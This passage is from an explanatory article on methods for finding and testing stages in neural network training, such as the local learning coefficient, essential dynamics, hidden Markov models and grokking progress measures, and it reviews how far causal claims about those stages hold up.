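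Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 weights on in-context regression. Each sequence contains pairs of inputs and outputs that follow a hidden linear rule, with some noise, and the network has to predict the output for a new input. By about step 1,000, it had learned to predict values near zero, the best guess if it ignores the earlier pairs. Between steps 1,000 and 40,000, it learned to use those pairs.

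During the next two stages, up to step 320,000, the network kept improving on typical sequences but got worse on those with unusually large inputs. Ordinary test loss showed only the improvement. The network's LLC fell sharply during these stages. Many weights in its final normalisation layer, which rescales activations, went to zero, and the researchers conjecture that this explains part of the fall. In the fifth stage, they again could not identify any significant change.

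The timing supports the stage boundaries, but some of the matches are loose. The language model's second stage ends at seven times the step where it begins, so finding something that changed during it is not very surprising. Nothing stood out in the last stage, yet the loss fell almost twice as much as in the third. Either the researchers' tests missed what the model was learning, or the gain came from many small improvements. The researchers do not claim their lists are complete, and they expect only large changes to show up in the LLC of a whole network. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) applies the LLC to single attention heads, which can help locate a change.

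### Essential dynamics

The same project also looked for turning points in the network's behavior. In a method called essential dynamics, researchers run each checkpoint on the same inputs and join its outputs into one long list of numbers. Principal component analysis then finds the few directions in which these lists vary most over training. Plotting the lists along those directions traces a curve, and a sharp turn in it suggests that the network has started to change in a different way.

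For the language model, the first three components explained 56%, 15% and 7% of the variation. Hoogland and colleagues counted a turning point only if it appeared at the same moment in the plot of every pair of components. They found two, at about steps 7,000 and 17,700, close to the ends of the second and fourth LLC stages. They found none near the other two boundaries. In the regression network, they found turning points at three of the four boundaries.

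The agreement is encouraging, but smooth curves with striking turns can also arise by chance. In a long random walk with many dimensions, the first three components explain about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variation, nearly the same shares as in the language model. The shares are therefore weak evidence on whether training has a simple structure, and the case for the stages depends on the timing of the turns. Analysing simulated random walks in the same way would show how often such turns line up by chance.

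### Comparing 53 measures

Many other measures could mark stages without knowledge of the task, and researchers had mostly studied them one at a time. *Tracking Training Phases in Compositional Learning with Task-Agnostic Measures*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, compares 53 of them. It fits a hidden Markov model to the curve of each measure. In this statistical model, the network is in one of a fixed number of hidden states at every checkpoint. Each state produces measurements scattered around its own average, and the network has some probability of moving to another state before the next checkpoint.

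*Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) used hidden Markov models to map many training runs at once. On modular addition, some runs took the shortest route through the states, while others made detours and finished thousands of epochs later.

The 2026 comparison used modular addition and a new multilingual version of it. The researchers could control how much successive transitions overlapped by changing the share of training data from each "language". The most consistently successful measures were the LLC, prediction entropy (how evenly the network spreads its probability over the possible answers) and PCA effective dimension (roughly, how many independent directions a set of vectors varies in).

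However, all 53 measures recovered overlapping transitions less well. Recovery got worse even when the researchers fitted the hidden Markov model directly to held-out accuracy, which they take as a hint that the hidden Markov approach is part of the problem.

Stages may be harder to find when they overlap. Suppose a network learns one language between steps 1,000 and 3,000 and a second between steps 2,000 and 4,000. It starts the second before it finishes the first, so there is no stage in which it has fully learned the first language and none of the second. A hidden Markov model also tends to cut a steady rise into steps, because each of its states has a fixed average. Language models learn many things at about the same time, so overlap is probably normal for them, and success on well-separated transitions is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

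### Separating the features from the last layer

*Two Speeds of Learning* (Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues, 2026) examines which part of a network is limiting its performance. It divides the network into an encoder, which produces the internal features, and a readout, which is the last layer. Fitting a new last layer had already revealed hidden features in modular addition. The paper adds measures that require the right answers but no knowledge of how to calculate them.

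The main measure is the critical dimension. This is the smallest number of dimensions onto which the feature vectors can be randomly projected while flat boundaries still separate them by right answer at least half the time. A low critical dimension means that the features separate the answers robustly. Another measure shows whether the readout's updates favour training or held-out examples.

The researchers applied these measures to grokking on modular addition, sparse parity and combining reorderings of five objects. About 20% to 80% of the critical dimension's total fall on training data came before held-out accuracy began to rise, as did 5% to 50% of its fall on held-out data. Under an existing theory, the critical dimension should stay level until that point, because the network at first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later starts to change them. Where this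 early fall was smallest, the theory is still close to right. Before grokking, the readout's updates favoured the training examples, and this bias was much smaller in comparison runs without grokking.

The same measures can also show when a late rise in accuracy is misleading. *Omnigrok* had reported grokking on images of handwritten digits, in a network with enlarged starting weights and only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. Chou and colleagues found that the network's features got worse before its held-out accuracy rose, and that neither the delay nor the worsening occurred under standard training. They conclude that the late rise did not reflect an improvement in features. They also point out that the network ended at about 80% accuracy, while a support vector machine, a simpler method, reaches nearly 98%. That comparison may be unfair, since 98% is typical of a support vector machine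 trained on all 60,000 images.

Chou and colleagues claim that their measures, unlike those built for a single task, apply to different tasks and architectures and show why held-out performance is poor as well as tracking progress. The results support both claims on small classification tasks. But the critical dimension describes the features for the whole task, so it can reveal hidden progress but not which sub-skill is behind it. The method also examines only the last layer, so it may miss features still forming in earlier layers.

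### Choosing the settings

None of these methods determines the number of stages from the data alone. POLCA requires a minimum cluster size, which was 150 digits in the arithmetic experiment, so a skill that affected only 100 digits could not have formed a cluster. With the LLC, the number of boundaries depends on how flat the curve must be to count as level.

Researchers must choose the number of states in a hidden Markov model before fitting it. They usually fit several versions and compare them with AIC or BIC, two scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra parameters. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) tracked 14 measures of a model's weights, and five states scored best on both. If each measure has its own average and spread in every state, a sixth state adds 39 parameters. With 200 checkpoints, the log-likelihood would have to rise by more than 39 for the sixth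 state to improve the AIC score, and by more than about 103 to improve the BIC score. Both scores measure how well the states fit the data, but states that fit well may not correspond to anything the network learned. Neighbouring checkpoints are also very similar, which can make extra states look better supported than they are.

Smoothing involves a similar compromise, because enough of it to remove false boundaries caused by noise may also erase short stages. The third stage of the language model lasted only 2,000 steps and changed the LLC by less than 2, so it would probably be among the first to disappear. The choice of time axis also affects which periods look level. Hoogland and colleagues measured the slope of the LLC against the logarithm of training time. If the LLC rises by 1 every 1,000 steps, that slope is 1 at step 1,000 but 50 at step 50,000, so the same steady rise could count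 as level early in training and as rapid change later.

The amount of computation these methods need varies widely. Prediction entropy and essential dynamics need only the network's outputs on a fixed set of inputs. The LLC requires a separate round of sampling at every checkpoint. POLCA needs curvature calculations and closely spaced checkpoints. In the arithmetic experiment, with measurements every 20 steps, it involved up to 125 million contributions (5,000 digits × 50 directions × 500 intervals). Kangaslahti and colleagues have tested it only on small models and suggest using directions that are easier to compute for larger ones. It makes sense to start with the measures that need less computation and use the others around the changes they reveal, but this works only if someone saved enough checkpoints during the run.

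### Naming a stage

A method that finds stages without prior knowledge identifies each one only by a range of training steps or a list of examples. A neutral label, such as "stage 2", is best until there is evidence for a better one. For a cluster of examples, getting that evidence means reading typical members and some near the edge, proposing a description, and checking whether new examples that fit it follow the same curve. For a stage of the whole network, it means measuring candidate skills at every checkpoint, including those outside the stage, to see whether the skills change most during the stage.

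A single name can also oversimplify what happens in a stage. The language model's second stage included learning both word order and common sequences, while its third and fourth stages were two steps in building one mechanism. Describing a stage as "steps 900 to 6,500, when the model began to use token positions" is safer than calling it "the grammar stage". If no test finds a matching change, as in the last stage of both networks, the stage should stay unnamed.

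## Testing whether a measured stage is real

Researchers can make weaker or stronger claims about a stage they have identified. The weakest is that the network's outputs changed in a certain order. A stronger claim is that a particular structure formed inside the network at a certain time, and the strongest is that later learning depended on this structure.

| Claim | Example | Evidence it needs |
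|---|---|---|
| Order of outputs | The network keeps to the displayed stones before it chooses well among them | The same held-out questions at every checkpoint, correct chance levels, and the same order in new runs |
| Timing of a structure | Most neurons settle on one frequency by step 1,500 | A measure that rises above its value in untrained networks, and sooner than similar measures of other structures |
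| Dependence | The network cannot generalise until its neurons have done this | An intervention during training that changes this structure and as little else as possible |

Researchers often support the claim that a network depends on a structure by damaging the trained network, as Naidu and colleagues did when they removed the carry from addition networks. This tests what the network needs at test time, which *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes from what it needs during learning. The two can differ because a network could need a structure while it learns and stop using it later, or end up using one that its earlier learning never required. Testing what a network needs during learning requires interfering with its training, as Zhao and colleagues did when they removed the feedback on one digit of a sum.

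### A causal claim that its author withdrew

A recent study of grokking shows how easily a claim about timing can turn into one about dependence. Sivasankar (2026), in *Circuit Synchronization Precedes Generalization*, trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and looked for a progress measure that does not require the finished network's frequencies. For each of the 512 neurons in one layer, one averages the activation over all pairs with the same sum and finds the wave that fits these averages best. The measure is the largest share of neurons that have the same best frequency, rescaled for chance:

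(share − *c*) / (1 − *c*), where *c* is 1 divided by the number of possible frequencies.

Addition modulo 97 has 48 frequencies. The signal counted as present once the score reached 0.80, which takes about 412 of the 512 neurons.

In all nine addition runs, the score crossed 0.80 before held-out accuracy reached 95%. The lead ranged from 500 to 3,000 steps and averaged 1,722. The first version of the paper, from June 2026, called the score the earliest available predictor and claimed to have direct causal evidence. The revised version makes no causal claim, since three parts of the original argument had failed.

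One was the significance test. According to the text, it shuffled the best frequencies among the neurons 1,000 times and recomputed the score. But the score depends only on how many neurons have each frequency, and shuffling does not change these numbers. Every shuffle therefore gives exactly the original score, so the test can never find anything. The pseudocode in the appendix describes a different test, which gives every neuron a random frequency. That test has the opposite problem, because almost any network passes it. The revision reports a generalised version of the score on multiplication modulo 97. Pure noise exceeded 0.023 only 5% of the time, but 200 untrained networks averaged 0.129, and one reached 0.370. (Neurons in an untrained network all read the same random codes for the numbers, which is probably why they agree more often than independent noise would.)

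The comparison with an older measure was also unfair. Sivasankar compared the score with a version of Nanda and colleagues' restricted loss, which measures how well the network performs using only its key frequencies. The score came from the first layer and the loss from the second. The loss also had to fall below 0.5 nats, where the typical probability of the right answer is 61% and the network has nearly solved the task. Neurons can agree on a frequency long before that. In eight of the nine runs, the loss crossed its threshold at the same checkpoint as held-out accuracy, and in the ninth it crossed later. The score's apparent advantage may have come entirely from its easier threshold.

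A more basic flaw is that the intervention never changed the signal. Sivasankar copied one network at step 1,000, when its score was 0.84, and continued training the copies with different amounts of weight decay. At strengths of 1, 2 and 3, the copies took another 3,000, 1,500 and 1,000 steps to generalise. This is decent evidence that weight decay controls the length of the last part of the plateau. But all the copies started with the same score, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if the neurons had not agreed on a frequency. At step 1,000, it also still took four frequencies to account for 90% of the median neuron's response to the sum, and this number did not fall to one until step 2,500. The network may therefore not have finished forming its mechanism by step 1,000, as the paper claimed it had.

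### What the revised study found

The revision compared the signal with memorisation, which is when the network fits its training data. Memorisation came before grokking in all 179 runs that grokked, and by a wider average margin than the signal did. Memorisation precedes grokking by definition, so a long lead in every run is no evidence of a special connection with generalisation. Memorisation already came before the signal in the first version's main run, where training accuracy reached 100% by step 1,000 and, according to the summary table, the signal crossed its threshold at step 1,500.

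A useful warning should also come earlier in runs that generalise earlier. Across the revised study's runs, the correlation between signal time and grokking time was only 0.18. If this is an ordinary linear correlation, signal time accounts for about 3% of the variation in grokking time. For the nine original addition runs, the published times give a correlation of about 0.10. Three of those runs crossed the threshold at step 1,000 and grokked at steps 2,500, 3,000 and 4,000. Two others crossed it at step 2,500 and grokked at step 3,000.

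The results on multiplication are more encouraging. In the first version, the score on multiplication modulo 97 crossed its threshold 10,000 steps after grokking. The network may have used a different method, or the score may have been computed with the numbers in the wrong order to detect waves. Multiplication modulo a prime becomes addition if one writes each nonzero number as a power of a suitable base. Modulo 7, for instance, 3² = 2 and 3³ = 6, so multiplying 2 by 6 amounts to adding the exponents 2 and 3. This gives 3⁵ = 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. A network that multiplies by rotation should therefore show regular waves when the numbers are arranged by exponent, but not when they are in their usual order.

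Sivasankar tested this with 20 networks for each of three primes. In all 60, the score reached a fixed threshold first when the numbers were arranged by exponent, but the fixed threshold favoured this arrangement. For the prime 97, the top 5% of untrained networks scored above 0.238 in exponent order but only above 0.051 in natural order. Also, even a layer organised perfectly around one wave in the exponents scores only about 0.35 to 0.40 in the wrong orders, so it could never reach a threshold of 0.50 in them.

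A fairer comparison requires the same rise from each starting point. With a required rise of 0.10, the thresholds for the prime 97 become 0.338 for the exponents and 0.151 for the natural order. The exponents still reached their threshold first in at least 16 of 20 networks for each prime, across several sizes of rise. If both arrangements were equally likely to come first, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 4 would happen about 1% of the time. The comparison is most convincing for small rises, because a rise of 0.35 brings the wrong orders close to their ceiling again.

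This method did not work on every task. The revised study also trained networks to combine the elements of six groups, which are sets of operations such as the reorderings of five objects. For these reorderings, the basis that theory predicts usually came first. For D16, a group of symmetries of a regular polygon, it came later than the dataset's arbitrary order more often than it came earlier in nine of ten comparisons. On four simpler groups it had no consistent advantage over the dataset order, though it did better than random orders. The multiplication result is therefore good evidence about when a structure appears in one kind of task, but it doesn't show that later learning depended on that structure.

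### Progress measures on another task

Even a well-supported progress measure may not work on a new task. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, adapted several established measures to parity matching, in which the network classifies whether two numbers from 0 to 47 have the same parity (both even or both odd). The correct answers for all 2,304 pairs form a checkerboard when arranged in a grid.

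The adapted restricted loss is computed from only the checkerboard part of the network's output, plus a constant. In four runs with plateaus of at least 5,000 epochs, it began to fall only about 50 epochs before the ordinary test loss. The excluded loss had risen during the plateau on modular addition, but here it kept falling and rose only around the time the network generalised. Weight movement levelled off early, whereas Barak and colleagues had found that the weights moved gradually throughout the plateau on sparse parity. Lin and Wang also found that the share of activity in the last hidden layer that followed the checkerboard stayed near zero until the network generalised.

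These results do not rule out hidden progress. The network might first learn the parity of each number separately, perhaps in an earlier layer, which the reported measures of the complete checkerboard would miss. Runs that improve more gradually might also give more warning, but Lin and Wang chose runs with a long plateau and a quick rise, and only 105 of 1,000 qualified. Still, these measures gave almost no warning in the four runs.

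Lin and Wang found an earlier change by disturbing the training. They copied the complete training state at many points on the plateau, changed the weight decay slightly for 500 epochs, then restored it and trained each copy until it generalised. Early in the plateau, the size of the weight decay change was not consistently related to how long the copies took to generalise. Later, stronger weight decay consistently made them generalise sooner, and weaker weight decay made them generalise later. This pattern appeared about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed network reached 90% accuracy.

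The result is available only after the copies have generalised, so it is not a 4,000-epoch warning. The method also needs a lot of training, with 81,190 copies for 30 runs of parity matching. The results suggest that the network's response to weight decay changes during the plateau, but they do not show which part of the task the network has learned.

A signal can also appear without the generalisation it is supposed to indicate. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) trained networks on half of the addition table modulo 97, as in an ordinary grokking experiment, but always kept mirrored pairs such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 in the same half. In ten runs with different seeds and splits, held-out accuracy stayed low. Yet the training loss showed the sudden spikes that earlier work had associated with grokking, and some frequencies stood out, although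 much less than in a network that had grokked.

This split keeps the number of training examples the same but removes some information. A random half of the table contains at least one member of about 75% of mirrored pairs, compared with 50% for this split. The networks may therefore have failed to generalise because they saw fewer different sums. That hardly matters for checking a signal, because a signal that appears when generalisation doesn't follow cannot be enough to predict it.

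### Interventions on the stage itself

To support a claim about dependence, the intervention must at least change the proposed cause. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, come closer to this than the weight-decay experiment did. Their signal is the normalised spectral entropy, which measures how evenly a network's activations vary across *d* directions. If direction *k* accounts for a share *p*ₖ of the variation, the entropy is

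−(the sum of *p*ₖ ln *p*ₖ) / ln *d*.

The entropy equals 1 if all directions vary equally and 0 if all the variation is in one direction. If 10 of 128 directions share the variation equally, it is about 0.47. In ten runs, the entropy fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, on average 1,020 steps earlier.

Truong and colleagues mixed the network's representations during training to prevent this fall. The networks generalised 5,020 steps later on average (*p* = 0.044). Mixing might also have changed the size of the weights, so in a further experiment they rescaled the weights to match an ordinary run. The delay was 8,304 steps (*p* = 5 × 10⁻⁵), and 28 of 30 networks still generalised eventually.

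This is much better evidence than a signal that merely comes first. But mixing representations could also make the task harder to learn for reasons unrelated to entropy. A useful control would disturb the representations just as strongly without preventing the fall in entropy. The fall is also not sufficient to cause grokking, since networks without attention showed it but did not grok. Truong and colleagues call the fall the primary causal driver in one place but disclaim a fully causal relationship elsewhere, and the disclaimer fits their evidence better.

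Chen and colleagues give a good example of how to test dependence in a language model. They trained BERT, a model that predicts missing words, and found a steep drop in loss between steps 20,000 and 30,000. At the start of the drop, some attention heads began to focus on grammatically related words, such as an adjective and its noun. Later in the same period, the model got better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

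To test whether this ability depended on the attention pattern, they added a penalty to the loss for attending to grammatically related words. With the penalty in place throughout training, neither the attention pattern nor the more complex grammatical abilities appeared. Rewarding such attention made the pattern appear earlier. Across normal training runs with different seeds, the strength of the pattern did not correlate with ability, so comparing those runs alone would have missed the link.

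A permanent penalty leaves some doubt about whether the model needed this attention to learn or only needs it to answer grammar questions. Temporary penalties address this. Removing the penalty at step 3,000 improved the model for a while, but the advantage was no longer significant after longer training. Keeping it past about step 6,000, when the model had started developing an alternative strategy, damaged performance and prevented the attention pattern from recovering for a long time. This damage remained after the penalty was removed, so it must have come from the penalty's effect on earlier learning.

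Another test is to hold a structure fixed throughout training and see whether the jump in the loss remains. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) did this with attention to the previous token, a common progress measure for the mechanism that continues repeated sequences. The loss still jumped in a similar way, so the formation of this attention pattern could not have been the whole explanation.

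It may not yet be possible to cleanly suppress larger changes in language models. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes an attempt to suppress a sudden change that occurs early in training. The researchers suppressed only two known signs of it, induction heads and attention to grammatically related words, because they thought suppressing the whole change would be difficult or impossible without fully understanding it. If later learning still occurs after a partial intervention like this, the parts of the change that were not suppressed may have been enough to support it.

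Adding a component from the finished model to an early checkpoint tests whether that component can produce the later improvement. *Copying Before Suppression* took the attention head that suppresses the repeated name in the finished model and put its weights into the early model, which still preferred the wrong name. In three model sizes, this recovered 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement in the preference between the two names. The head can therefore produce much of the improvement, but the experiment does not show that the model had to pass through its earlier, wrong preference to learn the right one.

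### The tests in order

The tests that need the fewest resources come first. Tests 1 to 5 mainly need saved checkpoints and some untrained networks, tests 6 and 7 need more training runs, and test 8 needs changes to the training.

1. Compute the measure on untrained networks with the same design. This excludes mistaking an effect of the architecture or the input for learning. Random noise is not an adequate substitute, as the tenfold gap between the two baselines for multiplication showed. It also helps to require that the measure stay above its threshold for some time, since many checkpoints give noise many chances to cross it.

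2. When comparing measures, require an equal rise above each one's untrained level. This excludes a win that comes only from a higher starting point. One should also work out the highest value each measure can reach, and avoid thresholds that one of them can never cross.

3. Compare the signal with a trivial one, such as the moment when training accuracy reaches 99%. This excludes treating any early event as a warning. If the trivial signal comes just as reliably before generalisation, the proposed signal has to offer something else, such as better predictions of when generalisation will happen.

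4. Try a rival decomposition. For a network's internals, this could be another basis or a random order of the numbers. For its outputs, it could be random sets of the same size as the proposed ones. This excludes a stage that almost any way of dividing up the task would produce.

5. Fix the thresholds, layers and examples before looking at the results. This excludes choices that happen to favour the hypothesis. In one of Sivasankar's group tasks, a control based on random orders came before grokking in only 1 of 20 runs at a threshold of 0.80, but in 19 of 20 at 0.50. Intermediate drafts had used the stricter threshold for the control and the looser one for the main measure, and wrongly concluded that random orders removed the signal. The researchers behind *Copying Before Suppression* avoided a similar problem by choosing attention heads on one set of prompts and testing them on prompts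 with other names and sentence patterns.

6. Repeat the result with new seeds and report every run, including those that fail. This excludes an accident of one run. The early preference for the wrong name in Pythia appeared in all nine additional runs that the researchers examined, with an average lowest accuracy of 27.7%. (Nine out of nine is less conclusive than it looks, since the 95% Wilson interval goes down to 70%.) If only certain runs qualify for the analysis, the result applies to runs of that kind.

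7. Predict when the later change will happen in runs that played no part in developing the measure. This excludes signals that always come early but have no relation to timing. The forecast should beat a simple guess, such as the average time in earlier runs. Truong and colleagues report an average forecasting error of 4.1%, but their 95% prediction interval is 6,000 steps either way, so a single forecast can be far off. Good predictions can still come from a common cause, such as weight decay affecting both events.

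8. Change only the proposed stage during training, by delaying it, preventing it or bringing it forward. This excludes a common cause, provided that the intervention has few side effects. Measure the stage afterwards to confirm that it changed, and compare the result with an equally strong intervention on something unrelated. If later learning still happens at the usual time although the stage is absent, it did not depend on that stage. If it comes later or fails, switching the intervention off before the final test helps to distinguish damage to learning from damage to the network's current answers.
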